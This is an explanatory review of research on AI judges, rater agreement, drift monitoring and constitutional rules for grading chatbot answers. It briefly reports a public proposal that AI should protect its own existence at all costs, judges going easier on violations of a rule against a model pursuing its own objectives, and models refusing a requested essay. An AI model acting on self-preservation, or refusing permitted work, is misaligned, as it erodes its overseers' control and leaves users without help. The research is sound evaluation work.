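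On some tasks, people agree closely and many AI judges agree with them. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers. Each model compared an answer with a reference answer and marked it as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. Three people also marked each answer this way, and the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.80.

Of the 54 models, 27 passed both of the researchers' tests. To pass, a model's scores had to correlate with the average human score at 0.80 or higher, and its kappa with individual people had to be close to or higher than the kappa between people. Four models agreed with people slightly more than people usually agreed with each other. The highest kappa was 0.813.

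The researchers suggest that such "super-consistent" judges may be more reliable than people or may oversimplify difficult cases. Random error in the human scores is a less surprising explanation. By the ceiling formula, if two people's scores have a correlation of 0.80 rather than 1 because each makes random errors, a judge with no errors should have a correlation of 0.89 with either person. A good judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other without oversimplifying.

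These results come from favourable conditions. The raters had relevant expertise and experience, studied model examples, and had to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot before continuing. They also had a reference answer to compare with, so they didn't have to decide for themselves what a good answer was. The study shows that an AI judge can replace a trained person on this kind of task, but not that the same judge could assess warmth or caution in a chatbot's answer.

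In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found that the same AI judges can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. They used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer independently, and so did five models: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The figures below are average correlations between pairs of raters.

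| Criterion | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges | Judge–person agreement as a share of agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 66% |

Task quality was the only criterion with a checkable answer, because raters could verify whether the response met the task's requirements. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the other two criteria as subjective. That is debatable for hallucinations, since it should often be possible in principle to check whether an answer invents facts. Raters may have lacked the time or knowledge to check, in which case how easily they can verify an answer matters more than whether a correct verdict exists.

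The study also shows how easily a developer could overestimate a judge. Comparing the judges with the average of all three people raised the correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519. That is above the 0.474 between two individuals, so the judges would seem better than people. But an average contains less random error than one person's scores, which makes it easier to match. A fair comparison would test the judge and a person against the same set of ratings.

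### The judge's mistakes and the raters' mistakes

A low correlation between judges and people could come from random errors by either group or from a lasting difference between them. The figures from Mukherjee and colleagues make it possible to estimate the lasting part, by dividing the correlation between judges and people by the highest value that random error would allow:

$$\frac{r_{\text{judge, person}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{judge, judge}} \times r_{\text{person, person}}}}$$

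This gives rough estimates of how closely the average of very many similar judges would match the average of very many similar people. The estimates are about 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability. A value of 1 would mean random error explained all the disagreement. On linguistic acceptability, a large difference would remain no matter how many judges and raters a developer added.

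Mukherjee and colleagues also found, using another method, that a group of AI judges converges on a view the judges share rather than on the view people hold. A developer who treats agreement among five AI judges as evidence that they are right could therefore be confident in a mistake all five share.

The judges didn't get this difference from the three people in the study, because they hadn't trained on those people's ratings. They may have got it from similar training text or from other people's preferences earlier in their training. Comparing their scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

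The lasting difference also can't be calculated if a dataset keeps only one human label per item. In a second dataset, of answers to health questions, the AI judges had a kappa of 0.445 with one another when they compared answers, but only 0.128 with people. The people's ratings had been merged into one label per item, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from unreliable raters.

Some faults are more clearly the judge's own. Mistral Large 2, one of the models Elangovan and colleagues tested, never gave a summary the lowest score for coherence and almost never gave the highest, although the human raters' median score was the highest possible for over 24% of the summaries. Training can widen a judge's range of scores without making the scores much more accurate. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on human labels in the health dataset, the spread of the models'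 scores rose from 32% to 107% of the spread of human scores, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that AI judges also often gave different scores when they rated the same text again, and that in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary. Consistency varies by task. When Elangovan and colleagues repeated their tests, the alpha across runs was 0.96 for Claude 3 Sonnet's MNLI labels, but 0.74 to 0.83 for three judges' coherence scores for summaries. A consistent judge can still be overconfident. On the MNLI items that divided people most, alpha was 0.04 among people and 0.93 across Claude's runs, so Claude kept giving the same answer to questions on which people had no clear majority view.

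Reversing a rubric's criteria can reveal another kind of inconsistency in an AI judge without new human ratings. For example, "the answer tells the user to stay within the stated dose" would become "the answer does not tell the user to stay within the stated dose." Exactly one of these must be true, so a judge that marks both as met, or neither, has made a mistake.

This test would be useful because a judge can look accurate by marking most criteria as met. In the HealthBench data, physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. A judge that always answered "met" would match 77% of their verdicts, but only 23% if someone reversed every criterion. That judge would score poorly on macro-F1, the metric HealthBench uses, but a slight lean towards "met" could be harder to notice.

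Faults that a judge shares with its raters are harder to find, because they raise its score in validation. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A judge that ignores length will match 50% of their choices, while one that always picks the longer answer will match 60%. If the developer compares the judges with the majority vote of five people instead, the second judge will match 68%.

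A developer who tries several judges or scoring prompts and keeps the one that agrees most with the raters could therefore choose the most biased one, even though it was never trained on the raters' labels. That judge would also exaggerate the raters' bias, picking the longer answer every time when they pick it 60% of the time. Testing the judge on pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length would expose the bias. Collecting more ratings from the same people would instead make the biased judge look even better.

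### When the judge changes

A developer may validate a judge once and then use it for months to monitor a product. If the product's average score falls, the product may have got worse, the supplier may have updated the judge without notice, or a colleague may have changed the scoring prompt. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell these explanations apart.

Before monitoring begins, the developer sets aside a group of items, called anchors, that people have already labelled. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their labels never change, so a change in the product can't affect these scores. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

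Li's method tests for such a shift by keeping a running total that starts at 1. With scores between 0 and 1, it first converts the judge's score $y$ and the human label $h$ into a gap, $g = (y - h + 1)/2$. To test whether the judge has become more lenient, it then multiplies the total by

$$1 + \lambda(g - q)$$

where $q$ is the average gap when monitoring began and $\lambda$ is the size of a bet, chosen using only earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1. Probability theory then guarantees that the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it. A second total tests whether the judge has become harsher. With two totals for one criterion, each must reach 40 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

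If an update made the judge score every anchor 0.1 higher, the gap would rise by 0.05. With a bet of 1, the total would then grow by 5% per anchor and pass 40 after 76 anchors. Real scores vary more than this, so detection could take longer.

A separate test monitors the product's scores. If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or within a set period after it, the method attributes the problem to the judge. If only the product alarm goes off in that time, it attributes the problem to the product. The method waits because a changed judge can trigger the product alarm first.

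Li tested the method by replacing one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method correctly detected the change of judge in all 60 runs. Li then gave a judge a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered the product's scores. The method attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on data from HelpSteer2 and in all 240 runs on a dataset of summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect.

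Li compared this with a common approach that repeats an ordinary statistical test, with a 5% false-alarm rate, every time a new score arrives. The repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition added another chance of a false alarm. Another standard method kept false alarms under control but detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash only 8% of the time.

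The anchors can show that a judge has changed, but not that it was right to begin with. If the original judge favoured long answers, that bias would be part of the baseline and never set off an alarm. The human labels can also become outdated. If a developer revises the guidelines and updates the judge's prompt to match, the judge might set off the alarm by applying the new rules correctly. People would then need to label the anchors again. And if the product gets worse just as the judge changes, the method will attribute the problem only to the judge.

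## Written principles applied by AI graders

When an AI judge replaces human raters and applies written principles, people still write the principles, decide which matter most and choose the examples used to test them. Any disagreement they leave unresolved passes to the judge, which can add inconsistencies of its own.

### One principle at a time

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's original method for training on AI feedback, dates from 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. In the first stage, a model trained to be helpful answers harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer using one principle drawn at random, and the model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, each with a new principle, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this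 new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge picks the one that better follows another randomly drawn principle. Those choices become the labels for reinforcement learning.

The label therefore depends partly on which principle is drawn. Suppose a constitution has ten principles, and a judge compares the brief answer A and the cautious answer B to the headache question. Three principles favour A, five favour B, and two are irrelevant. If the judge picks at random between the answers when it draws an irrelevant principle, B would win 60% of the comparisons over many draws. A reward model trained without a record of which principle was used would get the same 60–40 split as if four in ten human raters had preferred A.

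Random draws also give every principle the same weight. If the drafters added three more principles that favoured caution, B's share would rise to 69%, even if nobody had decided that caution should count for more.

Newer constitutions are less like lists. With *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic moved away from training Claude on a simple list, according to *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the document relies mainly on reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Anthropic uses the constitution to rank answers, and has also experimented with training on synthetic documents, some of which discuss who Claude is. Training on such documents can influence a model without a judge applying any rule.

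OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule one of five levels of authority. But *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) points out that published methods for training on written rules, most of them from 2022 to 2024, typically check one rule at a time and combine the results.

### Combining the same principles differently

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of combining principles matters. The researchers started from people's choices between chatbot answers in three datasets, including PRISM. A language model proposed principles that might explain the choices, and a model then decided which answer each principle favoured in new pairs. The researchers turned these principles into labels in several ways, such as giving an AI judge the whole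 list and asking for a verdict, or taking a majority vote of the separate verdicts from each principle.

On average, these two methods gave the same label for 73.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discarding or rewriting weak principles raised agreement to 78.4%.

With the improved principles, the judge matched people's original choices 65.5% of the time and the majority vote 64.6%. Each pair has only two answers, so whenever the methods disagreed, exactly one of them matched the human choice. The judge alone must have matched it on about 11% of pairs, and the majority vote alone on about 10%. A developer could switch from one method to the other, see almost no change in agreement with people, and not realise that more than a fifth of the labels had changed.

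The ten principles in the headache example could produce quite different training data:

| How the principles are combined | Label |
|---|---|
| Draw one at random | B 60% of the time |
| Take a majority vote | B every time |
| Follow the highest-ranked relevant principle | A or B, depending on the ranking |
| Let a judge weigh the whole list | Depends on the judge |

Even the first two methods, which both favour B, would train different reward models. A 60% preference gives B a score advantage of only 0.41, while unanimous labels push it as high as training allows.

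### What people leave unsettled

Some principles are too vague to give graders much guidance. He et al. cite instructions to choose the "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile" response. They note that vague wording can help lawmakers agree, because each can read it in their own way, and can help a rule adapt to new situations. When a law's meaning is unclear, courts can consult records of how it was drafted, but AI constitutions usually have no such records.

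Asking the public for principles creates more conflicts among them. For the Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for AI. They submitted more than 1,100 statements. One statement was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while another was that nobody should train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Someone also proposed that AI should protect its own existence at all costs.

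The organisers filtered the statements and reworded those with enough support as instructions for choosing between answers. He and colleagues argue that conflicts remained. For example, an instruction to be as helpful as possible often clashes with safety rules.

Definitions can also conflict within a single company. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe writing a definition of harassment at Cisco. They had to merge a public description, a workbook maintained by human reviewers and a prompt in the company's code. These sources contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, so an AI judge would have learned a different rule from each.

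To measure how much the choice of definition matters, Berlin and Swanda also had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, using four published definitions and two of their own. Any two sets of labels differed on at most 2% of conversations for hate speech, but on 21–59% for non-violent crime, a much broader category. Since the same model applied every definition, most of that disagreement must come from differences in the definitions people wrote.

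People also choose the examples used to test a set of rules, and those examples can hide problems. Liao and colleagues tested 57 rules on 500 conversations, but hardly any of the conversations broke some of the most serious rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors. A judge could badly misread such a rule without affecting the results. HarmBench sorts its examples into categories without saying exactly where the boundaries lie, so anyone who tests a filter against those categories adopts its unwritten boundaries.

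### A stress test of OpenAI's rules

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for situations that a set of rules fails to settle. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising their company's board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also created versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one value. After filtering, they had over 410,000 requests.

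Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described possible answers from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), then scored every model's answer on that scale. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more.

They then tested whether disagreement predicted faults in OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the full document and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied. They flagged an answer if at least two of the three judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

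| 1,000 requests from each group | At least one answer flagged | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

A separate comparison grouped requests by how much OpenAI's models disagreed on them. All five answers were flagged for 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer.

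A simpler explanation for much of the increase is that requests that divide the models may be harder, which would lead to more flags of every kind. When at least one answer was flagged, all five were flagged for 4.6% of random requests and 6.2% of those that divided OpenAI's models. Disagreement is a good way to find requests worth checking, but someone still has to read them to decide whether the rules or the answers are at fault.

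The cases the researchers read reveal problems with the rules. Some rules conflict when a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, because helping may break a safety rule and refusing may break the rule to "assume best intentions". Other rules are too loose to separate good answers from mediocre ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges rated all the answers equally compliant.

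Looking for disagreement between models can also miss problems. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges flagged every refusal. Zhang and colleagues note that the Model Spec's instruction to present any point on an opinion spectrum conflicts with its emphasis on facts.

The three judges often disagreed about compliance too. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5–76.8% of answers, averaging 72.3%. They would agree on about 52% by chance at these flag rates, so Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, is only 0.42.

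Claude was the strictest overall, but strictness explains only part of the disagreement. The flag rates and the agreement between Claude and o3 imply that Claude flagged about 23% of answers that o3 passed, while o3 flagged about 10% that Claude passed. Lowering Claude's flag rate to match o3's would still leave many disagreements.

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. Claude objected that the course left out well-established science, but o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. In another case, a model used an invented example to explain how loan decisions work. Claude did not object, but o3 did because the answer lacked a financial disclaimer.

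The verdicts also depend heavily on how the judges' votes are combined. For 9.7% of the most divisive requests, all five answers were flagged under majority voting. The figure would have been 49.4% if one judge's flag had been enough.

### One rule alone or among 57

An AI judge's verdict on a rule can also change depending on which other rules it is given. Liao and colleagues tested this with six judges and a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which reduced each rule to a line such as "Be warm" or "Do not lie". For each of 500 conversations, a judge assessed whether the chatbot's answer broke any of the 57 rules. In separate requests, the same judge checked the answer against each rule alone.

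If breaking any rule counts as breaking the set, the two methods should agree. With "yes" scored as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation when

$$Y_{\text{whole set}} \neq \max_i Y_{\text{rule } i}$$

In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot said it generally was, gave typical doses and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules. In another conversation, a chatbot told a slightly drunk passenger to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B flagged this as encouraging illegal behaviour when given only the rule against doing so, but judged the same advice safe when given the full set.

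All six judges became more inconsistent as the number of rules grew. They were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when applying two rules and 40–80% when applying all 57.

Some of that growth would happen even if seeing more rules never affected a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge checks one rule at a time and each check independently has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a good answer. With two rules, it would wrongly flag 4% of good answers at least once. With 57, it would flag 68%. If the judge correctly passed those answers when it saw all the rules together, it would count as inconsistent.

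Comparing verdicts on the same rule avoids this problem. Depending on the judge, 65–79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates when seen alone than when seen with the others. In almost all of these cases, the judge was more lenient when it saw the rules together. Many of the largest changes involved style, such as being concise or creative, but all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of the rule against a model pursuing its own objectives. The judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same reply, so mistakes in combining verdicts don't explain the leniency.

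The more lenient verdict may be the right one. Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, and courts routinely interpret one provision in light of others. An AI judge given only "Be curious" might fault a good answer for asking no questions, then reasonably ignore the issue when given the other 56 rules too. The melatonin case is harder to explain this way, because the other rules don't make the advice any less medical.

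Two remedies had mixed results: making the judge record a verdict on every rule before giving its overall answer, and showing it the Model Spec's levels of authority.

| Judge | Inconsistency when forced to check every rule | Inconsistency when shown levels of authority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Fell | Fell |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Fell | Fell |
| Olmo-3-32B | Fell | No significant change |
| Gemma-4-31B | No significant change reported | Fell |
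| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Rose | Rose |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rose | Rose |

Every judge was inconsistent on more than 20% of conversations, even when it could ignore everything below the highest of the five levels, which has 20 rules.

Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to make its verdicts on the full set of rules match its earlier verdicts on single rules, which cut inconsistency on new conversations from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the judge's full-set verdicts but only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts, mostly by extending the stricter standard it already used for single rules to the full set. They note that they could equally well have trained the single-rule verdicts to match the full-set ones, so the developer has to decide which standard is right.

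They also kept the judge fixed and had a model rewrite the rules to be less ambiguous. The two best versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent, while making only 4.0% inconsistent. Both versions ranked the rules explicitly and added exemptions. The exemptions may have helped partly by leaving fewer ways to break the rules.

If a developer trains a chatbot by checking one rule at a time, then tests it with a judge that reads all the rules together, the standard will probably be stricter in training than in testing. OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT raters created a similar mismatch. Liao and colleagues didn't test how training on inconsistent verdicts affects a model.

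### Would better rules solve the problem?

One response to these findings is for developers to write clearer rules. He and colleagues tested this with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. They first had five AI judges apply the rules to 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened on over 85% of them. Most chats have little to do with that rule, and its wording leaves unclear whether an answer that never mentions humanity complies.

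He and colleagues then had a language model rewrite five rules. To test each version, they gave one judge 12 approaches to interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or reading it broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 readings lead to the same verdict and approaches 1 as they split evenly. The final figures come from 5,000 conversations that were not used in the rewriting.

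| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" privacy, reputation and property | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought and religion | not contain content that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
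| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Judges applied the first three revised rules more consistently largely because those rules required less. For example, a soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so judges could disagree about whether it follows the original rule, but it clearly passes the revised one because it doesn't promote torture. If a user praised torture and the chatbot politely changed the subject, the answer would probably break the original rule and satisfy the revised one. He and colleagues acknowledge that this rule's meaning shifted, although their discussion reverses the order of the two wordings. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions found no substantial change in meaning.

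Low entropy isn't enough to make a rule good. A rule that every answer satisfies would have an entropy of 0, as would one that every answer breaks. He and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what the rule's writers intended.

They also tried keeping the wording and telling all five judges how to interpret it. Judges generally disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instructions. The best approach varied by rule, and only a few approaches improved agreement on the rule about humanity's benefit. Choosing an approach is also a policy decision, because narrow and broad readings give opposite verdicts on some conversations, and a developer who picks one to make the judges agree also decides those cases.

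Berlin and Swanda used a much more detailed definition of harassment. It runs to more than 300 lines and includes required elements, decision steps, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. They compared it with a paragraph-length definition by applying both to WildChat conversations. The table shows how often each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone intended harassment.

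| Judge | Disagreements per 1,000, short definition | Disagreements per 1,000, detailed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

The study's largest improvement was a 57-fold reduction in disagreements for GPT-5.4 Mini. The smallest was for Gemini on hateful content, where disagreements fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a difference well within the margin of error.

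Part of the gain may come from flagging fewer conversations. The detailed definitions exclude some things the short ones caught, such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI. Two judges can disagree on up to 50 conversations in 1,000 if each flags 25, but on at most two if each flags only one. Kappa would help correct for this, but Berlin and Swanda report raw disagreement rates.

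Researchers compared AI judges with people who had the same long definitions. Three models failed to agree unanimously on 8.4% of HarmBench conversations about non-violent crime, while three people failed to agree on 30.1%. People were supposed to assess each category separately, but often chose the single one that fitted best. For harassment, the rates were 3.8% for the models and 4.3% for the people, a difference of about two conversations out of 392. Long definitions therefore seem to suit AI judges better than people, at least where categories are broad and overlap.

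This result also makes it harder to interpret the 40–80% inconsistency that Liao and colleagues found with 57 rules. Their one-line rules left out nearly all of the Model Spec's explanations and examples, so their judges had to guess more than judges reading the full document would. Liao and colleagues expect longer constitutions to cause more trouble. The Cisco results suggest that extra detail can help, but that study gave judges one category at a time and didn't test whether they could apply dozens of detailed rules together.

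### Ambiguous rules and unreliable judges

Even with the detailed definitions, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed 191 times on the WildChat conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these disagreements and found that most were genuinely ambiguous. Typically, each model cited a different provision that was actually in the document. At least 30 disagreements involved role-play with characters based on real people, and more than 20 arose because a rule about slurs conflicted with an exemption for educational material. The longer document had settled many cases, but it also contained more provisions that could conflict.

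The definitions included settings for how cautious judges should be, such as "high" and "moderate", but the models interpreted these words differently too. People resolving the same cases had to rely on their own sense of how suspicious to be of the user.

GPT-5.4 Nano's mistakes were different. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus over whether to flag a conversation, Nano flagged it and Opus did not. Nano tended to react to harmful words and ignore the exemptions that followed, for example by treating fictional characters as real targets. The document already covered these cases, so rewriting it would probably help less than using a better judge.

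Asking a judge the same question twice can help separate differences in interpretation between judges from a single judge's inconsistency. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, when two different models agreed that a principle was relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. When one model repeated the task, it matched its own earlier judgement only 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that models interpret principles differently, which is probably right, but the single model's rate of disagreement with itself (19.5%) was about 70% of the rate between models (28%).

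Having a judge grade the same answer repeatedly can't fully show whether the judge or the rule is causing inconsistency, because a judge's verdicts may vary when the rule is ambiguous. If they vary on a clear rule, such as whether an answer mentions the maximum dose, the judge is the more likely cause. If several judges are each consistent but reach different verdicts, either the rule's wording allows more than one reading or some of the judges share a lasting bias. People can then check which provisions the judges relied on.

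The remedies differ as well. A developer can reduce a judge's random errors by asking it several times and taking the majority verdict. A majority vote would also produce a label for role-play about real people, but the developer would still have to decide whether such role-play counts as harassment.

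## Whether to audit human review before extending AI-assisted oversight

AI-assisted oversight, in which models help people judge AI outputs or judge in their place, depends on human ratings for training or testing. If those ratings contain systematic errors, the assistance can spread them and still appear to work well. Developers therefore have a reason to audit human review first, with planned checks of raters, guidelines and rubrics. They could also audit human review while extending AI assistance, using models to find the inconsistencies, or rely less on human ratings.

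### The case for auditing first

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether ratings are valid before deciding how to combine them, because the remedy depends on the fault. They would rewrite unclear questions, keep genuine differences of opinion, and exclude or give less weight to ratings that reflect no real opinion. A developer who takes a majority vote without knowing which case applies may well choose the wrong remedy. The argument also applies to AI judges and constitutions, since both rest on human judgments assumed to be sound.

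A study of knee X-rays shows how unchecked labels can make AI assistance look better than it is. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students decide whether each of 50 images showed osteoarthritis. The students did this once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI classifier, at least four weeks apart. The classifier was trained on a public repository's labels. The students matched that repository's labels 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% with help, a statistically significant gain.

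The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the same images without seeing the original labels. This panel graded 23 of the 50 as borderline between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%. The increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though two secondary tests detected a small gain.

Most of the original benefit came from the 23 borderline images. After seeing the classifier's verdicts on these, students changed 116 answers from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong, judged against the repository's decisions. The verdicts had mainly moved students towards those decisions on images that the panel couldn't settle.

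This doesn't prove that the panel was right. Its members agreed poorly with one another before discussing the images (kappa was 0.18 on the full five-grade scale) and tended to give higher grades than the repository's readers. When measured against the original labels, the gain on the 27 clearer images was also small and non-significant, so leaving out the borderline images mattered more than correcting labels. But a developer who had looked only at the repository's labels would have had no reason to doubt the 65.3%.

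### How much inconsistency is too much

One objection to an audit is that training tolerates a lot of noise. Reward models in the experiments described earlier mostly held up until 30–40% of labels were randomly flipped. To apply that result, a developer has to convert the inconsistency that an audit measures into an error rate. Suppose a rater has a stable preference for each pair of answers but records it wrongly with probability $q$, independently each time. Two labels for the same pair will then differ with probability

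$$2q(1-q)$$

If 20% of repeated labels differ, the error rate $q$ is about 11%. An error rate of 30% would make 42% differ. A developer who finds 20% inconsistency therefore has little reason to stop work if the errors are random.

However, repeat ratings can't reveal a bias that a rater applies every time, and training can magnify that bias. Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection similarly, noting that some inconsistency depends on rating conditions and so may not average out.

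Delay is a more serious objection, because the raters will keep making errors during the audit. Ghafouri and colleagues write that validity should "precede or accompany" other improvements, which would allow the developer to test new tools while the audit runs.

### Correcting ratings afterwards

If statistical methods could remove raters' errors from existing data, an audit would be less urgent. Examination boards have long used such methods to allow for harsh and lenient markers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI-written summaries:

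$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - s_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives summary $n$ a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$ on quality $i$, such as coherence. On the right, $\theta_n$ is how good the summary is, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on that quality, $s_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_{jk}$ describes how that rater uses the scale. For example, some raters rarely give very high or very low scores.

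Suppose a summary has a quality of 1 and every other term except severity is 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 will choose the higher of two neighbouring scores 88% of the time, while a harsh rater with a severity of 1 will do so 50% of the time. If only the harsh rater scores one model's summaries, that model will look worse than it is.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used data from an OpenAI study in which 15 raters scored news summaries on four qualities. The summaries came from 19 sources, including different models and human writers. An 11-billion-parameter model called T5 had the highest raw average of any model. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Unusually severe raters had scored one of these two models.

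The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers fitted the model separately for each source because they couldn't estimate a joint version. Each fit measures severity relative to the raters in that fit, so the corrected scores for different sources may not share a zero point. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept, and they had no independent measure of quality to check it against.

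The method also requires raters to score some of the same items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend about three to five raters per item, with enough shared items to link every rater to the rest. Even then, the method can't detect a bias that all the raters share, because that bias becomes part of $\theta$. It also treats lasting differences between raters as errors to remove. That makes sense if everyone is supposed to apply one company's standard. It makes less sense for the three psychiatrists who scored mental health answers differently, since they had different views of good care.

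Another approach is to give reliable raters more influence during training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RGPO. RGPO first estimates the true preference for each pair from the raters' votes, then scores each rater by how well their votes match these estimates. It then updates the estimates, giving higher-scoring raters more weight, and repeats the process until the results settle. The policy then learns more from pairs on which reliable raters agree.

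The difference in weight can be modest. If the raters are equally reliable and the method's scaling constant is 1, a three-to-two vote gets a weight of about 0.51 and a unanimous vote 0.88. Much of the effect comes from labelling pairs with no clear winner as ties and leaving them out. RGPO labelled 29% of pairs as ties in the MultiPref dataset and 32% in HelpSteer2, compared with 12% in each under simple averaging.

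RGPO improved most results on two automatic benchmarks. A Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref won 46.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard with RGPO, up from 43.7% without it. A Qwen model fell slightly on the same test, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came where ordinary training had sharply lowered performance. On HelpSteer2, one training method cut Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%. RGPO brought it back only to 25.6%, but after an adjustment for answer length, the RGPO model did better than the original.

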